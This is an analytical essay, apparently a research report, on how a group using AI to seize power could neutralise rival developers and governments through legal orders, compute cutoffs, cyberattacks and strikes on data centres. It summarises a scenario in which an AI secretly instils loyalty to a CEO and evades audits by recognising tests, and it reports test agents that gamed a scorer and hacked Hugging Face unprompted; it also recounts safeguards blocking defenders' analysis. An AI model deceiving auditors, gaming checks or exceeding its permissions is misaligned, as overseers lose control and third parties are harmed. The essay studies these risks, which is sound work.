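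A president can change these controls quickly. BIS (2026) says that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the November rule. It took effect on the day it was published, with 60 days afterwards for public comment. Controls can be loosened just as fast. McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit* describes a December 2025 plan to let Nvidia sell China its H200, a more powerful chip than any the United States had previously approved for export there. A president who seized power would already have most of the legal authority needed to cut off foreign rivals' supplies.

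Enforcement is less reliable. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI thinks the difference is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. A regime trying to cut off its rivals' chip supply would also face smuggling, and more governments might help the smugglers if they thought the regime was dangerous.

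### Finding chips and switching them off

Congress is considering the Chip Security Act, which would make exported chips easier to trace. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists inspections, statements from companies and signals from the chips themselves as possible methods. Signals would be the strictest option, because a chip would have to report its location when it came online. The US chip industry's trade association called the tracking requirements "potentially infeasible", but Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's staff privately told him they could do it.

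On 18 November negotiators were still deciding whether to include the Chip Security Act in the annual defence bill. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes a March version that gives the Commerce Department up to a year after the bill becomes law to start requiring these measures. Rehman has no legal background but sensibly points out that the text asks for "periodic" inspections, which needn't be a surprise, so a holder could move smuggled chips before the inspectors came.

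Some chip tracking is possible without a new law. In December 2025, Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that helps customers monitor their chips and could indicate which country the chips are in, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026). Radar Digital's *Jensen Huang testifies in Congress and Nvidia strengthens chip controls* (2026) reports that Nvidia will make tracking mandatory for certain foreign customers. If so, a group that controlled Nvidia or the US government could learn where many of its rivals' newer chips were.

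These measures could help find a chip, but none would let Nvidia or the US government switch off one that someone else already owns. The 2025 proposal for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees goes further, calling for chips that enforce rules on their own use. Whoever set those rules would have great power over everyone who bought the chips, but the millions of chips already in use wouldn't have this feature.

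A cloud company can cut off rented compute by closing the customer's account, without needing a special chip, and the US government can order American cloud companies to do so. OpenAI and Anthropic are much more vulnerable to this than a Chinese developer that owns its machines, even though they have better models and more compute. An American regime could shut down that developer's existing chips only with China's cooperation, a successful cyberattack or physical force.

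## How one holder could neutralise the others, and how fast

A group that has just seized power needs to neutralise its rivals before they can organise against it. It can use law and money against rivals at home, but may have to rely on hackers or missiles against those abroad. Downloaded copies of models could be at home or abroad, and nobody has a list of them.

Better AI would speed up only part of this work. Forethought expects AI that surpasses human experts to do a month's or even a year's thinking in a day. A regime with such AI could draft its orders and plan its operations within hours, but it would still have to wait for companies to comply or for its forces to get into position.

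### Orders and forced mergers

In the United States, the most obvious legal tool is the Defense Production Act of 1950. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), the 1950 act lets the president require companies to accept federal contracts and put them ahead of other work for national defence. A president might use it to make cloud companies run one favoured project's jobs first. If that project had enough work to fill every suitable chip, other developers' jobs would never run, even though nobody had formally shut those developers down.

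The Defense Production Act doesn't let a president simply take a company. The original version included a power to requisition property, but Congress let it expire in 1953, as Taxpayers for Common Sense notes. The remaining powers need regular renewal. They lapsed in October and November 2025, and the extension Congress passed that December ran only to 30 September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). A group that took power during a lapse would have to get the Act renewed or do without it.

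Using the Act to control an AI developer would also be new. Courthouse News reported that when defence officials threatened to invoke it against Anthropic, some experts called this unprecedented and expected legal challenges.

A court challenge to the seizure of rivals' chips could succeed quickly. On 8 April 1952, President Truman ordered the government to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The owners sued, the Supreme Court ruled against Truman 55 days later, and he gave the mills back. But a regime that ignored the courts would keep whatever it had taken, and even one that meant to obey them could do a lot with the chips in 55 days.

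The plotter could be a company's chief executive instead of the president. In *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, an October 2025 scenario from the AI Futures Project, Alex Kastner imagines the head of a fictional American developer, OpenBrain, getting the government to remove his competition. In August 2027 he has an AI secretly train the company's models to be loyal to him. The government then puts OpenBrain under an oversight committee without discovering what he has done.

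By early 2028, OpenBrain is three to six months ahead of its American competitors. The competitors' AIs still compete for influence and limit what OpenBrain's model can do without being detected. The model influences the committee, and both lobby for a single project with all the country's compute, supposedly to stay ahead of China. The president uses the Defense Production Act to effectively shut down the rival projects and give OpenBrain their compute, though officials may call the result an equal partnership.

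The chief executives of the other AI companies are suspicious and demand that their own AIs audit OpenBrain's. The government agrees, but the audit finds nothing because OpenBrain's model recognises the tests and can hide its workings from weaker AIs. Some of the executives do envy OpenBrain, and after the audit their complaints look like envy.

In this scenario the rivals lose their compute before anyone knows a seizure is under way. They think a lawful government has made a bad decision, so they object and then comply.

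Kastner assumes that one company and one country have a commanding lead, and accepts that any group would find it harder to act alone if several teams stayed close to each other. The lead is only three to six months, but it is commanding because AI is improving very fast in the scenario. If capability grew 1,000-fold a year, that lead would give OpenBrain's AI about 6 to 32 times the effective compute of its rivals'. In 2026 the leading American developers were a few weeks to two months apart, and progress was slower. An auditor that close behind the leader would have a better chance of detecting a hidden loyalty.

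The scenario also assumes that developers can give an AI the goals they want but that nobody can reliably check which goals it has. Kastner concedes that these assumptions are in tension. The AI Futures Project team's guesses range from 2% to 20% for the chance that a chief executive uses AI to become dictator, provided AI itself doesn't take over. The legal step looks doubtful too. The Act no longer includes a power to requisition property, so Kastner's president would have to stretch the power to set priorities or persuade the companies to agree.

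A merger wouldn't necessarily look like part of a plot, because some people want a single project for other reasons. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, examine a US national project that would race to build advanced AI and establish unilateral control over its development worldwide. They consider it unacceptably dangerous, partly because it could end in an authoritarian power grab. They list how such a project would bring in other developers, at home and abroad, among the questions that still need research.

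### Purchases and compute contracts

A regime could also buy its rivals, but big acquisitions are slow. Microsoft's purchase of the games company Activision Blizzard took almost 21 months from announcement to completion in October 2023. In February 2022, Nvidia gave up on buying the British chip designer Arm because of regulators' objections, almost 17 months after announcing the deal. A regime could tell its own competition authority to approve a deal, but it couldn't order foreign authorities to do so.

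Hiring a rival's staff is quicker than buying the company. In March 2024, Microsoft hired most of the employees of Inflection, an AI developer, and Inflection then turned to making AI for businesses instead of competing at the frontier. Hiring only works if the staff want to move. A hostile government won't sell its AI programme, and downloaded models have no single owner to pay.

Kastner suggests that OpenBrain could buy up chips instead of companies. It could outbid everyone for new chips, use them to improve its AI, earn more money and outbid everyone again. If AI also made chip factories more productive, new chips would soon outnumber the old ones. Rivals might not recognise this as an attack, because it would look like ordinary business. But the strategy would take a while to work, because rivals would still have the chips they already owned.

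Ending a compute contract is much faster. A cloud company can lock out a tenant such as OpenAI or Anthropic as soon as it decides to or a government forces it to, and the tenant notices immediately.

With a day's warning, a developer that rents its chips could probably copy its model's weights to another country within hours, but finding several hundred thousand spare chips would be close to impossible. It might then be able to run its frontier model only on a small scale, unless a foreign government with plenty of chips took it in. A regime that cut off its domestic rivals clumsily could therefore strengthen a foreign rival.

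### Cyberattack

A regime can use hacking against rivals that it can neither order around nor buy. The best-documented example of large-scale hacking by AI is from July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face without anyone at OpenAI telling them to.

The agents were taking a hacking test called ExploitGym, which includes some problems its makers thought might be impossible. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable internal prototype, without the safeguards OpenAI puts on its public products. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) describes how the agents turned a file-sharing system into a message board, where about 1,200 of them exchanged 70,000 messages.

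METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, investigated at OpenAI's request. Greenblatt (2026), summarising their findings for Redwood, writes that the agents took less than four hours to develop a cheat that worked on every problem, then spent the following days trying to get the automatic scorer to accept the cheated answers. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, mostly to find out how the scorer worked.

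The agents had reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw in another company's software. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the attack lasted from 9 to 13 July and involved about 17,600 actions, most of which failed. OpenAI said that its models broke into four accounts in total, at four publicly available services. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the agents collected credentials at Hugging Face, spread through several internal clusters of machines over a weekend and gained access to some internal datasets.

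Hugging Face's AI-assisted monitoring detected the intrusion. By 16 July the company had removed the intruders, rebuilt the affected machines and cancelled the stolen credentials. It found no sign of tampering with the models it offers to the public, but it still didn't know whose AI was responsible. OpenAI didn't know either when it contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, as a worried customer, to ask whether the attack had affected its data. An internal alert went off at OpenAI on 19 July, and on 21 July OpenAI announced that its own agents were responsible.

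Some of this favours a group planning to attack its rivals. The agents got deep into a technology company's systems within days, with no human directing them. Nobody publicly identified the attacker until it identified itself, eight days after the attack ended. A regime would keep quiet, which would make it harder for the victim's allies to know whom to punish. But a group that had just overthrown a government would be the first suspect.

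The break-in is much weaker evidence that AI can disable a rival, because the agents weren't trying to. Whenever they sent Hugging Face's cloud systems a destructive command, they used a setting that only simulates the result. They might have been able to do serious damage, but nobody knows how much, or how long repairs would have taken. To neutralise a developer, an attacker would have to destroy the weights and every backup, or keep the chips unusable for months.

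Hugging Face isn't a frontier developer either. A leading developer would have AI almost as good as the attacker's to search for intruders, and probably a bigger security team. That may not be enough. OpenAI, a leading developer, didn't notice for about a week that its own agents had broken into another company.

Hugging Face's investigators first tried to analyse the attack with Anthropic's models, but the models' safeguards blocked much of the work because they couldn't distinguish a defender studying an attack from an attacker. The team switched to the open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own machines and finished the analysis in hours instead of the usual days. A rival would therefore be wise to have a downloaded model ready before an attack.

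An attacker might prefer to take over a rival's AI rather than destroy it. Kastner mentions that OpenBrain's model could hack competing AIs and make them loyal to the company's chief executive. He isn't sure this is feasible, since cybersecurity may come to favour defenders as AI improves. Forethought raises a similar possibility for governments, whose robots and autonomous weapons could obey whoever hacked them.

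An attack on Hugging Face could interrupt downloads of open models, but nobody can hack a drive in a drawer.

### Physical attack on data centres

On 1 March 2026, at the start of the US-Israeli war on Iran, Iranian drones struck two of Amazon's data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a nearby explosion damaged a third in Bahrain. Two of the three Emirati zones of Amazon's cloud division, AWS, went offline, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE*. Banks, payment systems and delivery apps across the region had outages.

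*Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Iran's strikes were probably the first deliberate air strikes on data centres in any war. An Iranian news agency said Iran chose the Bahrain site because such centres support enemy military and intelligence work. The US military runs some of its work on AWS, including Anthropic's Claude for certain intelligence tasks, but it isn't known whether the strikes affected any of that work. Drone attacks disrupted the Bahrain service again later that month, according to *Amazon's cloud arm says Bahrain service disrupted after drone attacks* (Arab News, 2026).

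The damage lasted a long time. *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that in September AWS announced it couldn't recover data stored only in one of the Emirati zones, and that its Bahrain region was still effectively offline. Yet most customers had resumed work in other regions, using backups or data they could still reach.

A few drones made buildings unusable for at least six months, but most of their tenants stayed in business. A frontier developer would find it harder to recover than a bank would, because it would need an enormous number of specialised chips elsewhere. Justin Copie, who runs an AWS partner company, said after the September announcement that people don't realise how scarce computing capacity already is.

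Disabling a whole country's AI would take far more than three strikes, because most AI chips are outside the largest data centres. Still, the biggest sites are easy to find, and their security is mainly meant to stop spies and saboteurs on the ground. Chris McGuire, a former official at the US National Security Council, has suggested that data centres in the Middle East might need missile defences.

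Governments are the only rivals with the forces for such an attack, and they can't hide one for long. At home, a regime could send police into a data centre to take the chips intact, so it wouldn't need missiles.

### Rivals with nuclear weapons

An attack on a nuclear-armed country's data centres could end in nuclear retaliation. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) discuss two conditions for superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at almost all mental tasks, to give one state a decisive military advantage. The state's military power would have to grow too quickly for others to keep up, and the growth would have to leave a nuclear power unable to credibly threaten retaliation. They observe that the United States might win an all-out war with China but isn't willing to risk losing a major city to win it.

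Removing a rival's ability to retaliate is extremely hard. Suppose the rival has 200 nuclear weapons and the group has a 99% chance of destroying or disabling each one before the rival can use it. On average, two would survive. If each attempt succeeded or failed independently, the group would have about a 13% chance (0.99²⁰⁰) of getting all 200. To raise that to 90%, it would need about a 99.95% chance of success against each weapon.

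The chances of stopping each weapon might not be independent, because an attack on the rival's command system might stop every weapon at once or fail and leave them all usable. The group would have to risk its own cities on an attack it could not rehearse on the real system.

Kastner thinks a complete world takeover might be the more likely outcome if OpenBrain's AI were much more powerful than China's and technology didn't heavily favour defence. OpenBrain's AI could then help with missile defence or sabotage nuclear systems. But in the main story, the chief executive makes a deal with China to divide Earth and space into spheres of influence. China keeps its weaker superintelligent AI but gives Americans no help.

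A nuclear-armed rival also has a reason to strike first. Katzke and Futerman argue that if it expected to lose its deterrent, it might launch a limited attack on the leader's data centres and chip factories while it still could, judging the risk of escalation more bearable than permanent insecurity. The group could avoid this by keeping its project secret, but Katzke and Futerman think a project of the necessary size would probably be impossible to hide.

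Barnett and Scher describe a world in which states hold back one another's AI by threatening sabotage. Each state would need to see roughly what the others are doing and be able to interfere, and Barnett and Scher are unsure how stable this would be. These arguments concern races between established governments, and Katzke and Futerman explicitly assume that states act rationally to protect themselves. A regime that had been in power for two weeks might be harder to predict, and its rivals would know less about what it was willing to risk.

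### Four years with the only atomic bombs

The United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons from July 1945, when it tested the first one, until 29 August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its own. During that time it didn't disarm the Soviet Union or stop its bomb programme, and the monopoly gave it little control over Soviet policy. Soviet leaders rejected the American plan for international control of atomic energy, backed the communist takeover of Czechoslovakia in February 1948 and began a blockade of West Berlin that June. The bomb may have deterred an invasion of Western Europe, but it's hard to prove that Stalin would otherwise have ordered one.

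One reason is that the United States had very few bombs. It had about 9 in mid-1946, 13 a year later and 50 in mid-1948, and it kept none of them assembled. In May 1949 a military committee under Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon assessed a planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities. The committee expected the attack to cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40%, but not to force a surrender by itself or seriously slow a Soviet advance into Western Europe. The Soviet Union could therefore retaliate against American allies before it had nuclear weapons.

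American leaders also had little desire for a preventive war. They had sent most of their troops home, and the public had just lived through a world war. They thought they had time, because US intelligence considered mid-1953 the most likely date for the first Soviet bomb.

The United States thus failed to neutralise one determined rival despite a four-year lead in the most powerful weapon of the time. This is a reason to doubt that a lead of a few months in AI would be enough, though a weaker one if the leader is ruthless. A group that had just overthrown a government might be willing to attack. AI might also relieve the shortage that held the Americans back, by speeding up the production of weapons as well as their design. But if factories still took years to build, the group would have its plans long before it had the forces to carry them out.

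### Picking off rivals one at a time

The group's chances also depend on whether its rivals fight together. In 1914 the British engineer Frederick Lanchester described a simple model of this. Suppose two forces of sizes A and B are equally good, and every surviving unit destroys enemy units at a constant rate k:

dA/dt = −kB and dB/dt = −kA

Under Lanchester's square law, A² − B² stays constant during a fight, where A and B are the sizes of the two forces. A force's strength depends on the square of its size because a bigger force both does more damage and has more units to absorb the damage it takes.

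Let the group have 40 units and each of three rivals have 20. Together the rivals have a strength of 60², or 3,600, against the group's 1,600, so they win and keep about 45 units. If they fight separately, the group wins every time:

| Group's opponent | Calculation | Units the group has left |
|---|---|---|
| First rival | √(1,600 − 400) | About 35 |
| Second rival | √(1,200 − 400) | About 28 |
| Third rival | √(800 − 400) | 20 |

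The group does even better if it can take over a rival intact, as OpenBrain does. If it absorbed the first rival's 20 units by legal order, it would have 60. It would then beat the other two rivals even if they joined forces, by 3,600 to 1,600.

The model assumes that each unit can find a target and aim at it. When neither side can see what it is shooting at, Lanchester's linear law applies instead, and equally good forces lose units at the same rate. The group would then lose 20 units beating the first rival and its last 20 against the second, leaving the third untouched. Scattered copies of an AI model are closer to this case because they are hard to find.

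The square law also accounts for quality. It defines a force's strength as its effectiveness times the square of its size, so 40 units that were 2.25 times as effective as the rivals' would equal 60 ordinary ones. But nobody knows how to convert a lead in AI into a measure of effectiveness. Agents and chips aren't soldiers, and a single surviving nuclear weapon could outweigh everything else in the calculation. Studies of real battles have also given the square law only mixed support. The arithmetic is useful mainly as a reminder that rivals with more combined strength than the group can still lose if they let it fight them one at a time.

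A regime would probably start with domestic companies, because it can neutralise them quickly and keep their chips. Foreign governments would usually see this and have some time to prepare. The times below are rough judgments based on the cases above, and assume that the regime controls the government and the courts don't stop it.

| Means | What it needs | Time | Visibility | Domestic company | Foreign state | Scattered copies |
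|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal order | Legal authority, companies that obey | A day to issue, days to months to take effect | High | Yes | Only its supplies and its assets under the regime's control | No |
| Forced merger | The same, plus staff who stay | Weeks to months | High, but the motive may be hidden | Yes | No | No |
| Purchase | Money and a willing seller | Weeks to hire staff, up to two years to buy a company | Moderate | Often | No, but the regime can outbid it for chips | No |
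| Ending compute contracts | Control of the cloud company | Minutes to days | Obvious to the tenant | Yes, if it rents | Only for compute it rents from the regime's companies | Only copies on rented machines |
| Cyberattack | Strong hacking AI and a weakness to exploit | Days to break in, unknown for lasting damage | Low at first | Perhaps temporarily | Perhaps in part | Hardly |
| Physical attack | Armed forces within range | Hours to strike, months of damage | Very high | Yes, but police are enough | In part, at the risk of war | No |

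## Whether rival developers and governments would resist

A rival that still has its models and chips after a seizure of power can resist, stay out, bargain for a share of power, or join the group that took over.

| Choice | What a developer might do | What a government might do | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resist | Refuse to serve the regime, sue it, help its opponents | Impose sanctions, sabotage the regime's AI, threaten force | The regime retaliates and nobody else joins in |
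| Stay out | Go on serving ordinary customers | Withhold judgment and keep trading | The regime turns on it later |
| Bargain | Trade access to its models for some independence | Recognise the regime in return for security guarantees | The regime breaks the deal once it is stronger |
| Join | Run the regime's AI | Become its ally | It goes down with the regime |

These choices overlap. A cloud company that keeps renting chips to everyone, including the regime, may think it is staying out while it supplies most of what the regime needs. Rivals can also change their minds. A cautious one would probably first wait to see what the others do, but if they all wait, the regime consolidates its power.

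### Developers have no troops

A developer could use its models to hack the regime's networks, but that would give the regime an excuse to arrest its staff. Otherwise, a developer that wants to resist has to rely on other people to act.

A rival developer's most useful partners are those with troops. The developer could give its best model to an army unit that rejects the seizure, or to a foreign government, and help them defend their networks and check the regime's AI for hidden loyalties. This works only if some part of a state is willing to resist. Courts can rule that an order is unlawful, but they depend on officials and soldiers to enforce the ruling. Customers can refuse to switch to the regime's preferred supplier. A developer could also threaten to cut customers off, but a cutoff would hurt banks and hospitals before it hurt the regime.

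Staff can resign or refuse to work for the regime. This threat is serious while a developer needs hundreds of experts to run and improve its models, but it weakens as AI takes over more of their work.

Developers could gain influence as governments come to depend on them. Cotra argues on the blog Planned Obsolescence that police and armies will increasingly need AI to protect people from other AI. An army with several good suppliers could drop one whose AI proved loyal to the supplier's chief executive, but if one company had pulled far ahead, the army would have no good alternative. Cotra suggests requiring companies to sell any model they use internally, so that the leader couldn't keep its best AI to itself. A regime that seized power could repeal this rule, but it might inherit fewer secrets if the rule had already been in force.

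### A game with three rivals

Suppose three rivals each decide whether to resist without knowing what the others will do, and resistance succeeds if at least two of them act. The payoffs are invented:

| | Resistance succeeds | Resistance fails |
|---|---|---|
| A rival that resisted | 10 | −10 |
| A rival that stayed out | 8 | 4 |

If resistance succeeds, a bystander benefits because the regime is gone and someone else took the risk. A resister benefits slightly more, perhaps because it has more say in what happens next.

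If all three rivals resist, each gets a payoff of 10. A rival that dropped out would get 8, so none has a reason to drop out. If nobody resists, each gets 4, and a rival that resisted alone would get −10. Both outcomes are stable, even though every rival prefers the one in which all resist.

Which one they end up with depends on what they expect of each other. Let p be the chance that each of the other two resists, and assume they decide independently. A rival that resists fails only if both others stay out, which has a probability of (1 − p)². Its average payoff is

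10 − 20(1 − p)²

If it stays out, resistance succeeds only when both others act, so its average payoff is

4 + 4p²

If each of the other rivals has a probability p = 0.5 of resisting, both choices are worth 5. Resisting is better when p is higher, so a rival should resist only if it thinks each of the others is more than 50% likely to resist.

That threshold moves a lot when the game changes:

| Change to the game | How likely each other rival must be to resist |
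|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| The regime offers bystanders a deal worth 7 if resistance fails | 64% |
| Failed resisters lose 30 instead of 10 | 68% |
| The regime removes one rival first, so both of the others must act | 70% |
| The other two will either both act or both stay out | 87.5% |
| Bystanders expect the regime to turn on them, and get −5 if resistance fails | 14% |

A regime can raise the threshold with bribes, threats or an early attack on one rival, which gives it another reason to defeat its rivals one by one. The last row is the most encouraging for resistance, because rivals who think they will be next don't need much confidence in each other. A regime therefore has a strong incentive to persuade each rival that it won't attack them.

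Rivals can't solve the problem just by promising to resist. Each is better off if the others resist, whatever it does itself, so it would make the promise even if it planned to stay out. Action is more convincing. Once one rival has visibly and irreversibly started to resist, either of the others can make resistance succeed by joining in. It would get a payoff of 10 for joining and at most 8 for staying out, so it should join. If the first rival can count on this, it can safely go first.

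In practice, the regime might neutralise the first rival to resist before a second one acts. Other rivals might also doubt that two are enough. The game assumes everyone knows how many AI developers or governments it would take to dislodge a regime, but nobody does.

### Why coups depend on expectations

Soldiers face a similar choice during a coup, because each wants to end up on the winning side. Singh's *Seizing Power* draws on 300 hours of interviews with coup participants and a dataset of 471 attempts from 1950 to 2000. According to a review in War on the Rocks, Singh rejects the idea that a coup is like a battle or a violent election. Plotters bluff that most of the army has already joined them, which Singh calls "making a fact", as Australian Outlook reports. In the game, the same bluff means persuading each rival that p is close to zero. If they all believe it, nobody resists and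 the claim comes true.

Singh's argument draws heavily on Michael Chwe's work on common knowledge, according to Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first*. Something is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone else knows it, and so on. A radio broadcast can create common knowledge in a way that a series of private phone calls can't. Public announcements would work for resisters too. If three governments announced sanctions together at a press conference, each would know that the others had publicly committed.

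Singh also found that coups by higher-ranking officers succeed more often. One likely reason is that colleagues expect others to follow a general. By the same reasoning, a large government or a leading developer would be better placed to start a resistance than a small one.

In some ways, AI developers and foreign governments would find it easier to coordinate than soldiers do. Soldiers in a capital may have only a few hours to choose a side, and they may have to shoot at each other if they choose differently. Foreign governments can talk securely and probably have days or weeks to decide. But soldiers mostly want to end up on the same side, while AI developers compete for the same customers and governments compete for power.

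This could make resistance less stable. Suppose a bystander gets 12 if resistance succeeds, because the resisters have worn themselves out. It is then no longer stable for all three to resist, because each would get 12 by dropping out and only 10 by resisting. Two can still resist while the third watches, but each would prefer to be the one watching, so they might spend the first few weeks arguing over who should go first.

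### The Pentagon and Anthropic

American developers faced a small version of this problem in 2026. Anthropic had let the US military use Claude, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that the Pentagon's AI contracts allow "any lawful use", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to agree, and Anthropic refused on 26 February.

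President Trump then ordered federal agencies to cut ties with the company, MeriTalk reports. On 3 March, Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the Pentagon's systems was a significant supply-chain risk. Three days later, the Pentagon ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products as soon as practical, and within 180 days.

Anthropic filed two lawsuits because the government had made two designations under different laws. A federal court in California blocked one designation on 26 March while the case continued (Anthropic brief, 2026). On 8 April, an appeals court in Washington refused to pause the other, though it accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*, 2026). The Pentagon reaffirmed that designation in June (Miller, *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain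 risk designation, appeals court told*, 2026).

The final rulings also split. In August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled against the government, writing that it had wanted to make a public example of Anthropic and had no real basis for thinking the company would sabotage its model. But on 25 September the Washington court upheld the other designation by two votes to one, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). The majority thought Claude's restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make the model unreliable in military operations. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law doesn't treat a contractor's honest enforcement of its restrictions as a supply chain risk.

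On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the court probably will, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Anthropic argues that the September ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. If that's right, the ruling makes it riskier for the next developer to resist alone.

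The other developers didn't act together. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon on the night Anthropic's deadline expired, and said the agreement contained similar limits. OpenAI could reasonably say that it protected the same principles by negotiating. But the deal made it easier for the Pentagon to do without Anthropic, which is what a regime would want from a developer's competitors.

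More than 30 employees of Anthropic's competitors OpenAI and Google, including Google's chief scientist Jeff Dean, filed a brief supporting Anthropic within hours of its lawsuit (Zeff, 2026, *OpenAI and Google Workers File Amicus Brief in Support of Anthropic*). They warned that punishing a leading AI company would damage American competitiveness. They acted quickly and publicly, but they were a tiny fraction of the two companies' staff, and filing a brief is a much smaller sacrifice than resigning.

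A seizure of power would be very different from this case, in which an elected government disputed the terms of a contract and defended itself in court. Anthropic lost an important customer but kept its models and its access to chips, and in June it released the model that took first place on the ECI. Its competitors had little reason to think their own survival was at stake. They might be more willing to resist if someone had overthrown the constitution, or less willing if resisting could put them in prison.

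The timing of the court rulings is probably the most useful evidence. Anthropic got its first court order 23 days after Hegseth's formal determination, but waited more than six months for a ruling on the other designation. A developer whose cloud providers had locked it out couldn't wait that long.

### Would states sabotage a bid for dominance?

Governments have more ways to resist than developers do. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang claim that states would sabotage any rival that tried to dominate the world through AI. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction, and they think it already describes relations among the major AI powers.

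They argue that a state should fear a rival's superintelligence whether or not the rival can control it. If the rival loses control, everyone is in danger. If it keeps control, it can impose its will on everyone else. Other states will therefore try to disable the project before it succeeds. Hendrycks and his co-authors describe increasingly aggressive ways to do this:

1. Spies read the developer's messages and find out what it is building.
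2. Hackers or insiders secretly corrupt training data or model weights so that training goes badly.
3. Hackers openly attack cooling systems or power plants.
4. Armed forces strike data centres.
5. The attacking state threatens targets that have nothing to do with AI.

Defending a project against all this would be very hard. Putting a large data centre deep underground could take three to five times as long as building a normal one, and total costs could reach several hundred billion dollars, yet insiders and hackers could still get in.

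If the claim is right, governments might not need to coordinate much, because one saboteur could be enough. In a version of the game where a single rival can make resistance succeed and still gets a payoff of 10 for doing so, every rival should resist, whatever it expects the others to do.

But the saboteur may suffer retaliation. Suppose it gets only 6, while bystanders still get 8 if somebody acts and 4 if nobody does. Each rival would then prefer that another act. If all three follow the same strategy, each acts with a probability of about 29%, and there is about a 35% chance (0.707³) that nobody acts. They could avoid this by agreeing who will act, but that rival would have to accept 6 while the other two get 8.

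Critics also question whether there will be a clear threat for states to sabotage. Patell and Guest (2026) say in *Demonstrating Restraint* that it is far from clear that AI could give any state a decisive strategic advantage, partly because of the threat of nuclear retaliation. Foreign governments might doubt that such an advantage is possible, that the United States is about to get it, or that the United States would use it to threaten their survival. If a government gave each of these three conditions a 50% chance, assuming the earlier ones held, it would see a one-in-eight chance of the outcome it feared. That might justify a lot of spying and hacking, but perhaps not a missile attack on a nuclear power.

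Patell and Guest note that researchers disagree sharply about how likely preventive conflict is, and they place Hendrycks and his co-authors among those who consider it most likely. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) also doubt that the winner of an AI race could dominate everyone else. They still count preventive war among the dangers of racing, because governments might attack if they merely believed that the winner would dominate them.

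Past behaviour gives mixed support to the sabotage argument. Hendrycks and his co-authors mention that the philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. The United States did neither, and the Soviet Union and China both built nuclear weapons. They also mention Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear enrichment equipment. These cases suggest states are much more willing to use deniable sabotage than open force.

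Deniable sabotage may be too slow after a seizure. Corrupting a training run delays the regime's next model, but the regime already has one that helped it take power. It could keep using that model to watch its population and replace uncooperative officials. Sabotage would still help if it gave rivals a few more months to catch up.

### Buying off foreign governments

A regime could try to persuade foreign governments that they have nothing to fear from it. Patell and Guest discuss how the United States might do this with costly signals, which are actions that a government with bad intentions would be unwilling to take. One kind is a public promise that the government could not break without damaging its reputation.

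Powerful AI would make such promises harder to believe. The country might become so strong that it no longer cared about its reputation, so a government with aggressive plans could behave well until it had the advantage. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. They also describe a type shift problem, in which a country's leaders may change, or the same leaders may want more once they realise they can get it. Both problems would make it especially hard for a group that had just broken its own country's constitution to convince other countries.

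The promise may not have to be very convincing, though. Patell and Guest note that foreign governments might expect the advantage to be temporary and need reassurance only until they catch up. These governments also don't have to feel safe, as long as they don't feel threatened enough to go to war. A regime that mainly wanted to be left alone while it dealt with opponents at home could benefit even if the promise worked for only a year.

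### States have often failed to unite

Balance-of-power theory, which is much older than AI, predicts that when one state threatens to dominate the rest, the others will ally against it or build up their own strength. The evidence for it comes mainly from modern Europe.

Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth (2007), in *The Balance of Power in World History*, tested the theory elsewhere through eight case studies by specialists, including the Assyrian Empire of 900–600 BCE, ancient India, China's Warring States, the rise of Rome, and East Asia between 1300 and 1900. They examined whether power stayed balanced and whether states tried to keep it that way. They counted an action as balancing only if it aimed to check the potential hegemon, so a state that allied with the hegemon against a neighbour was doing the opposite.

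One state repeatedly came to dominate most of the others. Kaufman and his co-editors conclude that balance is not the normal condition of international politics. They give several reasons why balancing fails, and most resemble problems in the three-rival game. Some states hope that others will do the fighting, and some join the rising power for a share of the gains. States may also disagree about which neighbour is the real threat. The rising power encourages all of this by making separate offers to each state.

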